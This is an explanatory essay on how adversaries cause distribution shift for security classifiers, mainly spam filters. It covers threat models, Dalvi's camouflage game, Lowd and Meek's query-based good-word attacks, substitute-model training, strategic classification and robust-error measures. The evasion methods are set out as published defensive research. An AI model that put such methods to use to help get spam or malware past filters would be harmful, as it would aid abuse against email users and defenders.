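# Distribution shift when an adversary chooses the inputs: how classifiers generalise in security settings

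## What is distribution shift, and what changes when an opponent chooses the inputs?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. It is one of the most common reasons a model with a high test score performs badly after release. Most of its causes are unintentional, such as changing seasons, worn camera lenses and new customer habits. In computer security, people can also cause it deliberately. Developers build spam filters, malware detectors and chatbot filters to stop particular people, but those people choose what to send next and have a strong incentive to send whatever the system gets wrong.

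### Classifiers and their test scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "legitimate". Developers usually build classifiers by supervised learning. For an email filter, they collect messages that people have already labelled and turn each into a list of features, such as its words, length and sender. A loss function measures how much the model's output disagrees with each label, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training messages, which statisticians call the empirical risk. The developers want to minimise the expected loss over all the mail the filter will ever receive, but they do not have that mail.

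The empirical risk tends to understate a model's error on new messages, since a model with enough parameters can memorise its training messages. Developers therefore hold back part of the labelled data, train on the rest and count the errors on the held-out part. By convention, the class they want to catch, here spam, is called "positive". Suppose the held-out part has 1,000 messages, 400 of them spam, and the filter produces the following (invented) counts.

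| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 360 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Legitimate | 6 (false positives) | 594 (true negatives) | 600 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of spam that the filter flags, which here is 360/400, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, which is 6/600, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, which is 360/366, or 98.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which gives 720/766, or 0.94. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two values, so high precision cannot make up for a poor true-positive rate.

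The plain error rate here is 46 in 1,000, or 4.6%. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, calls it misleading to judge a spam filter by that number, because the two kinds of error do such different amounts of harm. A missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a legitimate message that the server deletes may be important. Precision and F1 change with the proportion of spam in the test set even when the filter stays the same, which becomes a serious problem where hostile inputs are rare.

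### The i.i.d. assumption

The error count on 1,000 old messages is a guide to next month's mail only under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Identical distribution makes the held-out messages a fair sample, so the expected error on them equals the expected error in use. Independence makes random sampling errors average out. If the measured error rate on n messages is e, its standard error is √(e(1 − e)/n). For an error rate of 4.6%, that is about 0.7 percentage points on 1,000 messages and 0.07 on 100,000. The same averaging applies after release, so a filter with a 4.6% error rate will get close to 4.6% of the mail wrong in a week with enough messages.

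*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, concludes that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions relate. In its extreme example, the pictures reaching a cat-and-dog classifier keep exactly the distribution they had in training, but every label flips, so that what people called cats are now dogs. A developer who has only the new pictures, without labels, cannot tell that anything has changed.

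The assumption is often too optimistic even without an opponent. Test data can come from the same distribution as the training data while neither resembles what users send. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a summary of a lecture to a security workshop, describes a photograph Goodfellow took on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading image classifier of the time returned only the tag "material". His family were not sure it was an apple, but they could tell it was fruit. Benchmark collections tend to hold tidy, well-presented pictures, so a score on them measures performance only on pictures of that kind.

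### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be an input and y its true class. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between the training domain and the domain of use. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x) times P(y | x) or as P(y) times P(x | y), and the common names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

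In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and class, P(y | x), stays the same. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka (2024) gives the example of a spam filter whose users receive much longer messages than those in the training set, from senders in different time zones. This is covariate shift if length and time zone are related to spam in the same way as before.

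Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Raschka's filter is trained on a set that is half spam and then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. Real proportions vary at least as much. Fawcett reports a month of one person's email in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%, and cites a survey of research datasets in which the share ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. The security company Kaspersky (2026) estimates from its own telemetry that spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025.

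The relation P(y | x) can change too. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) gives a simple example in which users start marking as spam a category of mail they used to accept, so the correct label for the same messages changes.

Researchers disagree on what to call this last kind. Raschka calls it concept drift, while *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls it concept shift. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on detecting drift in security data, measures concept drift as the change over time in the joint distribution, so a change in either factor counts. This broader sense suits security better because an analyst looking at a year of new malware can seldom tell which factor changed. From here on, concept drift means distribution shift that builds up over time.

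Distribution shift is common in spam. Fawcett observes that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam became common, and strong evidence for a while afterwards. Then the police caught the people responsible, and spam of that type declined quickly, though variants kept circulating. In April 2003, many spam messages advertised playing cards with the faces of Iraq's most wanted men. Within a year, hardly any of the words specific to that campaign still helped predict spam. When Fawcett tested weekly word frequencies in an archive of spam from 2002, he found some terms that recurred all year, some that appeared in a burst and then vanished, and at least one, "christmas", that presumably returns every December.

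These categories are harder to separate in real email, and which one applies can depend on the classifier's features. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied a large corpus of malicious email using detectors for text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They calibrated the detectors on email from before ChatGPT's launch, which almost certainly no such model had written, and conservatively estimate that by April 2025 language models were producing at least about 51% of the spam in the corpus. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use the models to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. For a filter that works from the full meaning of a message, this is covariate shift, because the wording is new but an offer of fake pills is still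 spam however well it is written. For a filter that counts spelling mistakes, P(y | x) has changed as well, because a message without mistakes is now less likely to be legitimate than it used to be.

### The opponent and the threat model

The inputs to a classifier can change in response to its decisions even when nobody intends harm. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. Spammers adapt to filters deliberately, as part of their business. In Fawcett's account, they have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail, and each improvement in the filters gives them a reason to change what they send.

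Security researchers describe such an opponent in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, what they can change, and what resources they have. Without a threat model, it is unclear which attacks a "robust" classifier is supposed to withstand. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, treats the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability as the main parts of a threat model.

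An attacker may want to get hostile inputs past the system while it otherwise runs normally, make the system useless to its legitimate users, or extract private information from it. Attackers also differ in how specific an error they need. In Goodfellow's example of a building that uses face recognition at the door, an intruder gets in only if the system misidentifies him as somebody who has access. A spammer needs a less specific error, but he still benefits only when the filter lets spam through, not when it blocks legitimate mail.

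Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware and must have some idea of the kind of features it uses, or their changes to the program would have no effect. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, that the white-box assumption is very strong. They say its main use is to test a system against the worst case.

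Capability covers what the attacker can control or access, and within what limits. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as access to the model's answers and any limits on the attacker's control over labels. The limits matter as much as the powers. A malware author can rewrite a program in many ways, but it still has to run and do its damage, and a spammer's message still has to make sense to a buyer.

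The remaining factor is the attacker's budget, which covers how many attempts he can make, how much time or money he has, and how far he can alter an input. Biggio and Roli's closest term for this is attack strength. They recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against attack strength, and sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one that is more accurate without an attack becomes less accurate than the other as the attack gets stronger. Which one a developer should prefer depends on the budget he expects the attacker to have.

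### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can poison a model during training by inserting or altering some of the examples it learns from, so that the finished model is faulty. Evasion happens after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged; the attacker chooses or alters an input so that the model mislabels it. A spam filter that its operator keeps retraining on users' reports is exposed to both attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning attacks on spam classifiers back to 2008. The discussion from here on covers evasion, because it changes the inputs a trained classifier receives.

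Biggio and Roli date research on adversarially chosen inputs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could defeat simple filters while leaving the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same shortly afterwards. The field drew wide attention only about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make a deep neural network misclassify it.

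### How an attacker breaks both halves of the assumption

Goodfellow argues that security has to do without the i.i.d. assumption altogether, because an attacker violates both halves of it. The inputs stop being identically distributed because the attacker looks for unusual ones. His example is a stop sign that researchers had altered so that an image classifier would misread it. The change need not be small or hard to notice. He counts his own apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Spammers likewise began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where filters built to analyse text could not read it, as Biggio and Roli recount. Defenders responded with tools that extracted the words from the images, the spammers altered the images, and the defenders trained new classifiers on visual features.

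The attacker's inputs are not independent, because he bases each attempt on the classifier's answers to earlier ones. Once he finds an input that the classifier gets wrong, he can send it every time, which Goodfellow calls the "test set attack". The standard error worked out above therefore does not apply to the attacker's traffic, and a measured error rate of 4.6% does not limit the share of his messages that get through.

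Much of this is formally covariate shift, because the inputs change but P(y | x) does not. A reworded spam message is still spam. Raschka ranks covariate shift as typically the least troublesome kind, though he adds that a severe case can still do great harm. A standard repair is to retrain with each training example weighted by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. But Dive into Deep Learning points out that this method requires every new input to have had some chance of appearing in training. An attacker can send inputs that had no such chance, for which the weight would be infinite and there would be no training example to apply it to. The new distribution can also change again when the defender adapts. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) emphasises that this kind of drift depends on the classifier in use, so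 replacing the classifier gives the attacker different mistakes to look for.

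## Why does an adversary make distribution shift worse than ordinary change does?

The harm from a shift depends on how far the inputs move and where they move to. An attacker moves them towards the classifier's mistakes, which ordinary change does only by chance. A short calculation shows how much more harm an attacker can do.

### The most that a shift can cost

Suppose every input has one fixed true class, and let the error region E be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. If p is the old distribution of inputs and q is the new one, the error rate is p(E) before the shift and q(E) after it. The total variation distance between p and q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. E is one such set, so the error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance.

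An attacker can reach this limit. Let r be the old error rate, and suppose the attacker replaces a share a of the traffic, spread evenly over all of it, with inputs from the error region E, in the proportions in which they already occurred there. The classifier still gets a share r of the untouched traffic wrong, and it gets all of the replaced traffic wrong, so the new error rate is (1 − a)r + a, which equals r + a(1 − r). Every input inside E has become more likely and every input outside it less likely, so E is the set with the largest gap between its old and new probabilities. The distance is therefore a(1 − r), which equals the rise in error.

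With r = 1% and a = 5%, the error rate rises from 1% to 5.95%, and the total variation distance is 4.95%. An undirected shift of the same size would occur if 4.95% of the traffic started coming from a new source whose messages resemble nothing in the old data. If the classifier does as well on the new source as on the old traffic, the error rate stays at 1%. If it errs ten times as often on the new messages, the overall error rate rises to 1.45%, and if it does no better than a coin toss on them, it rises to 3.43%. An operator who monitors only the total variation distance would get the same reading in all these cases.

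The overall figure of 5.95% also understates the attacker's success, because every message he moved gets through and he can keep repeating the ones that work.

In most of the research that *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) discusses, the attacker alters natural examples slightly, so the new inputs look much like the old ones. The total variation distance can still be large, because it does not depend on how alike two inputs look. If an attacker changes one pixel in every photograph, almost none of the new photographs could have appeared before, so the distance is close to 100% and the limit allows any error rate.

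### A shift that responds to the classifier

Fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the model that classifies them, as the loan applicants in Oxford shoes did. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who discover that one huge transaction is likely to trigger a detector and start making smaller ones more often.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argue that learning algorithms built for concept drift cannot handle an adversary, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. They model the problem as a game between Classifier and Adversary, and work it out for naive Bayes, which was the standard kind of spam filter at the time. A naive Bayes filter scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in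 legitimate mail. It adds up the scores as if the words were independent pieces of evidence, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose a message scores 4.0 above the threshold, and the spammer knows many words that each lower the score by 0.25. If the filter scores only the words present, each of these words is about 1.28 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, which is weak evidence. But adding sixteen of them lowers the score by 4.0, to exactly the threshold, and the message gets through because the filter flags only messages above the threshold.

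In the game, Classifier first trains on untampered mail, on the assumption that nobody will tamper with later mail. Adversary then moves, and he can alter spam but not legitimate mail. Each alteration has a cost. For every spam message that the filter would flag, he finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, which Dalvi and colleagues call its minimum cost camouflage. He makes the changes only if they cost less than he gains from delivery. If each added word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, the sixteen words above are worth adding. A message scoring 6.0 above the threshold would need 24 words, so he leaves it unchanged and the filter catches it.

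Classifier then moves again, knowing how Adversary disguises spam. For each innocent-looking message, Classifier considers every original spam message that Adversary would have turned into it, adds up their probabilities, and uses the total as the chance of seeing the message if it is spam. Classifier also discounts the possibility that a message is unaltered spam if Adversary had the means to disguise it, since a real spammer would have done so.

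Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
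|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 of 481 | 94 of 481 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

Twenty words were enough to cut the share of spam the ordinary filter caught from four-fifths to none. An ordinary shift can be much milder. To imitate drift without an opponent, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection, made up of conference announcements, job advertisements and other people's spam. After they set aside the difference in the proportion of spam, both filters did only slightly worse than when trained on the second collection.

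The adversary-aware filter recovered almost all the lost performance when spammers could only add words, but it was given the spammer's costs and the value he put on a delivered message, and the spammer planned his changes against the old filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, call these assumptions unrealistic, and Dalvi and colleagues themselves expect each player to have only a rough guess of the other's costs.

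When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with a spammer who added words to his messages, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. Once the spammer had put the same words into enough spam, the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so he dropped them. The words then disappeared from spam and became signs of legitimate mail again, so he started adding them again.

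### What attackers learn from the classifier's answers

Dalvi's spammer knows the filter completely. In 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer who knows less could evade a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled before May 2004. The maximum entropy filter uses the same kind of word scores as naive Bayes but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They tested both filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May 2004. They set both to a false-positive rate of 10% and attributed some of those false positives to users' labelling mistakes.

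In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek asked how many words the spammer needs to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They compared a spammer who has no access to the filter and must guess words from public collections of text with one who can send test messages and see which are blocked. The table gives the best result from guessing and the average results of a quick and a thorough search with test messages.

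| Spammer's access | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| Test messages, quick search | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Test messages, thorough search | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Feedback from the filter cut the number of words a spammer had to add by a factor of about four for naive Bayes and more than sixteen for maximum entropy. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers having padded their mail with random words so often that the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

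On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer with feedback could beat it with far fewer words. The filter got its accuracy partly by giving some words very large negative scores, and a spammer who finds those words needs only a few of them. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller scores, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected even smaller scores to make it more robust but less accurate on unattacked mail.

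Whether it is worth sending tens of thousands of test messages depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for a spammer who wants to get ten million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Attackers may also be punished for failed attempts. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who may be arrested if he fails to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded door with someone who can upload fake images from anonymous accounts as often as he likes to see which ones a detector flags. The intruder can also practise safely if he can buy his own copy of the system.

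An attacker can use feedback even when he has too few attempts to find a way past the filter by querying it directly. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who collect their own examples, label them with the target's answers, and train a substitute classifier on the result. They can then prepare attacks against the substitute and try only the promising ones on the real system. Lowd and Meek think random errors in the filter's answers would not stop this kind of learning for long, because an attacker can repeat his tests and average out the errors.

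### Cheap features and strategic classification

An attacker makes the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, gives each feature its own cost per unit of change and sums the cost of the changes over all features. Dalvi and colleagues prove that the attacker gives up if his best reduction in score per unit of cost is smaller than the message's distance above the threshold divided by the value of delivery to him. If his best words each lower the score by 0.25 at a cost of 1, and delivery is worth 20, he gives up on any message more than 5.0 above the threshold. If he finds words that lower it by 0.5 at the same cost, that limit rises to 10.0.

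A feature can predict well in old data but poorly once the classifier is in use. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children do better when their parents own more books, and uses the number of books to decide admissions. Books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody will read. A web address that leads to malware is a better feature for a spam filter, because a spammer who removes it defeats the purpose of the message.

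In Hardt and colleagues' game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant may then change his input before Jury classifies it. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of his changes, so he changes a rejected input only if the changes needed to get it accepted cost less than 2. Jury wants the final decision to match the true class of the original input. The best classifier for Jury, given this response, is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the game theory term for games in which one side commits first.

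Suppose each book costs a household 0.02 on this scale, and the school wants only families that originally had more than 100. If it sets the bar at 100, any family with at least one book will buy the rest, because 99 books cost 1.98. If it sets the bar at 200, only families that already had more than 100 gain by buying enough to reach it. Hardt and colleagues prove that moving the bar in this way is optimal for a class of "separable" costs, which includes cases where each state has a price and Contestant pays the difference when he moves up. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the bar from labelled examples. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also defines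 a more modest goal, a classifier that is only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They report that it beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed little and the assumed cost function was very inaccurate. But the model suits school admissions better than crime. The raised bar works only if honest applicants also respond to it. A family with 150 books that has never heard of the rule is now rejected, and people who write ordinary email do not study the spam filter and rewrite their messages to pass it. A bank and a thief also lack the kind of common interest that led Hardt and colleagues to choose their framework. They preferred it to earlier zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides.

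The assumptions about costs are also hard to meet. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs make it free to move between any two inputs in at least one direction, which is seldom true. Jury must also know the costs, but a real defender can only guess what a change costs an attacker. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that requirement and has the defender learn from how people respond over many rounds.

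Contestant knows the published classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead studies people who have to estimate it from examples, as most attackers do. Assuming exact knowledge is more cautious for a security test, and Hardt and colleagues defend it by arguing that information about a secret classifier can leak or be worked out from its decisions. Assuming that Contestant plays only once is less cautious. The agents in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) return many times and plan for their total gain, so a patient attacker might accept a few blocked messages now if they make a later filter easier to beat.

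### Late labels and the race to retrain

A defender can retrain on the attacks he has seen, but he first needs people to label them. Lowd and Meek tested how well retraining works once the attacks are labelled. They split their 10,000 test messages in half, padded the spam in one half with good words, and added that half to the training data with extra weight. They tested both the original and the retrained filters on the other half, with and without the attack.

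Before retraining, the quick-search word lists reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 62.52%, and the thorough-search lists reduced it by 87.22%. For the maximum entropy filter, the reductions were 99.76% and 99.94%, respectively. After retraining, the largest reduction in any condition was 0.15%, and most filters blocked slightly more spam than they had originally.

This result is encouraging for retraining, but it assumes the defender already has thousands of labelled examples of the attack. Lowd and Meek say its value in practice depends on which side reacts faster, and that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the defender. Suppose a spammer needs ten days to find a new word list, and the operator needs two days to collect labels and retrain. Each list then works for two days in ten. If the operator also needs ten days, the spammer always has a list that works. The same delay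 usually does less harm under ordinary drift, because the inputs change little in two days when change is gradual, whereas a spammer can send as much as he likes on the day he finds the list.

Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which the designer studies each attack after it happens and can do nothing about attacks nobody has seen before. They recommend that designers simulate attacks and prepare for the serious ones before release, so that some of the labelling is done before a real attack.

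### When does retraining settle down?

If a model changes the data and the developer retrains it on the new data, the process might converge or continue indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it converges. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

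The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A stable model need not be performatively optimal, which means having the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. An operator with a stable spam filter has no reason to retrain it, but another filter might let less spam through once spammers had responded to it.

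The convergence condition limits how much the data may change in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The map from models to data distributions is ε-sensitive if, for any two models, the distance between their distributions is at most ε times the distance between their parameters. They also require that the loss function's slope change at a rate of at most β and that the function curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrainings bring the model more than a thousand times closer. If it is 1 or more, convergence may fail.

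Perdomo and colleagues give a small example in which retraining fails. A model forecasts a number between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the developer keeps retraining on the last outcome, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much as Dalvi's filter alternated between two levels of performance.

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, and Perdomo and colleagues were the first to prove that retraining can work there. But an attacker who always picks the best option can easily violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose two words lower a spam score by 0.250 and 0.249, and a spammer who needs only one of them puts the first in every message. If retraining swaps the two values, the parameters barely change, but the spammer now replaces that word in every message. If his spam is half of the traffic and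 each word counts as one feature, present or absent, ε would have to be at least 500, whereas the theorem requires it to be less than γ/β, which is never more than 1.

Performative prediction also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. But a spammer who has spent a year learning about a filter will not go back to his first clumsy attempts if the operator reinstalls it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews extensions in which the data take time to respond or several organisations retrain at once, and finds that the convergence results all depend on some regularity assumption about the response. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) likewise notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what each person wants, as strategic classification does.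 A smooth response is a reasonable assumption for a large population of borrowers who each adjust a little, but it fits much less well when a few spammers all switch to the same new word.

### Why importance weighting fails

Importance weighting, the standard repair for covariate shift, weights each old example x by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x in the old and new data. The weighted average loss on the old data then equals the average loss on the new data, because p(x) times q(x)/p(x) is q(x). This holds as long as p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is and the relation between input and class has stayed the same.

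The weighted average leaves out any kind of input that training never covered. Suppose a spam filter was trained only on text messages and gets 2% of them wrong. Spammers then switch to images, which grow to 10% of the traffic, and the filter misses every one. The true error rate is now 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. But each text message in the training data gets a weight of 0.9, and there are no image messages to weight, so the weighted estimate is 1.8%, slightly lower than the error rate before the attack.

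A little coverage does not help much. If one training message in 10,000 had been an image, each image would get a weight of 1,000. A training set of 100,000 messages would contain about ten images, and the estimate for a tenth of the traffic would depend on those ten. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 100,000 weighted messages give about as much precision as 990 unweighted ones.

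Camouflage also breaks the requirement that the relation between input and class stays the same, because a filter classifies a message only by its features. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a combination of words appears in 0.1% of legitimate messages and 0.001% of spam. A message with that combination has about a 1% chance of being spam. If spammers now disguise 1% of their messages to match it, the chance rises to about 91%. Giving more weight to the old examples with that combination would only make the filter more likely to classify such messages as legitimate, because nearly all of those examples were correctly labelled legitimate.

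## How does worst-case evaluation differ from average-case evaluation?

A spam filter's error rate depends on who chooses the messages. The same filter might have an error rate of 2% on spam as it normally arrives, 15% when a spammer can alter each message slightly, and 100% when the spammer can send anything. Researchers report all three kinds of figure, and a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge how safe a classifier is.

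### Four measures of error

Suppose a filter scores each message and flags those above a threshold. In an invented sample of 1,000 spam messages, the filter misses 20 because they score at or below the threshold. Each of the first four points above the threshold contains 130 messages, evenly spread, and the rest score higher.

The average-case error is the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution that the classifier gets wrong. For a distribution p and error region E, it is p(E), which here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

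The distributionally robust risk is the classifier's highest error rate on any distribution in a set U of distributions near p. In symbols, it is the maximum of q(E) over all q in U, and it depends heavily on what U contains. *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) works through a case in which the attacker cannot alter his inputs and controls only the base rate, the share of inputs that are hostile. The intrusion detector in this case raises an alarm for 75% of attacks and 50% of harmless events. An operator who believes every alarm will be wrong half the time if there are no attacks, because half of the harmless events raise an alarm. If he instead treats one event in five, chosen at random, as harmless and trusts the detector on the rest, his error rate is 40% at every base rate, and no other strategy has a lower maximum.

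The adversarial error is the share of inputs x drawn from p for which the classifier gets some input x′ within a distance ε of x wrong, meaning that x′ is in E. If the spammer can lower any message's score by up to one point, he gets another 130 messages through, and the adversarial error is 150 in 1,000, or 15%.

The worst-case error is the error rate when the attacker chooses every input and can repeat the same one, so it does not average over different inputs. If a spam filter misses even one message that suits the spammer, he can send it every time, and the worst-case error is 100%. For a classifier that answers partly at random, the worst-case error is the highest probability of error on any single input.

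### The link between distribution shift and adversarial examples

The distributionally robust risk measures the effect of a change in the whole distribution of inputs, while the adversarial error measures the effect of changes to individual inputs. They are equal if U is the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around p, which is the set of all distributions that can result from p when each input moves by at most ε.

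For the first half of the proof, moving each input in p to the worst point within its reach produces a distribution in U, because no input moves by more than ε. The ordinary error rate on this distribution equals the adversarial error, so the maximum error rate over U is at least as large as the adversarial error. For the second half, let q be any distribution in U. Each input in q started no more than ε away, so if the classifier gets the moved input wrong, the original input had an error within reach and counts towards the adversarial error. The error rate on q therefore cannot exceed the adversarial error.

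In the example, the spammer who lowers 130 scores by up to one point creates a new distribution of spam on which the filter's ordinary error rate is 15%. A test with adversarial examples therefore measures error under the worst distribution shift in a particular set. These shifts can introduce inputs that had no chance of appearing in the old data, and importance weighting fails for such inputs.

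The argument assumes that a moved input keeps its true class. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, enforce this by setting the distance between examples of different classes to infinity. The set of inputs within ε of an error region can also be too irregular to have a probability under the standard theory. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, say that neglecting such difficulties has led to incorrect proofs. They extend the theory to cover these sets and prove the equality for error rates and a very broad range of loss functions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) give shorter proofs under narrower conditions.

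The equality fails if the limit applies to the average move rather than to every move. A limit on the earth mover's distance, which Perdomo and colleagues used to measure how far data respond to a model, is of this kind. A spammer allowed an average of one point per message can divide 1,000 points among 1,000 messages however he likes. The 20 that already get through need none, and those just above the threshold need only a fraction of a point. He therefore has enough to get another 510 messages through, which are all those within about 3.9 points of the threshold, and the error rate rises to 53%. Bai and colleagues mostly limit the root-mean-square move, which penalises long moves more heavily. Under that limit, the error rate would be 39%.

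The realistic limit depends on what constrains the attacker. A limit on each message suits a spammer whose text must stay readable, while a limit on the average across messages suits one with a fixed amount of labour to divide among them. Most research on images uses the limit on each input. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) started with image classifiers already trained to resist attacks under that limit, then trained them further against attacks under an average limit. The classifiers became more resistant to the average-limit attacks and kept their resistance to the per-input ones, though the gains were smaller for classifiers originally trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

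Some adversarial error can be unavoidable even for the best classifier. Suppose half of all mail is spam, with legitimate messages' scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and spam scores spread evenly from 6 to 16. Because the scores overlap, no rule based on them can have an average-case error below 20%. If an adversary can change any message's score by up to one point in either direction, no rule can have an adversarial error below 30%. Pydi and Jog show that adversarial error can be zero only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the farthest the adversary can move an input. Otherwise the adversary can move an input from each class to the same place.

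### How far apart the measures are in practice

For image classifiers, the gap between average and worst case can be large even around one input. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that random noise must be very strong to change the output of most neural networks. Yet for virtually any image, some alteration too small for a person to notice will change the output.

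Much of the difference between worst-case and average-case error comes from geometry. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Only movement in one direction changes the total, and a random change in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. With 10,000 features, random noise has to be about 100 times as large as a well-aimed change to move an input across the threshold. Testing with random noise therefore measures a kind of average-case error.

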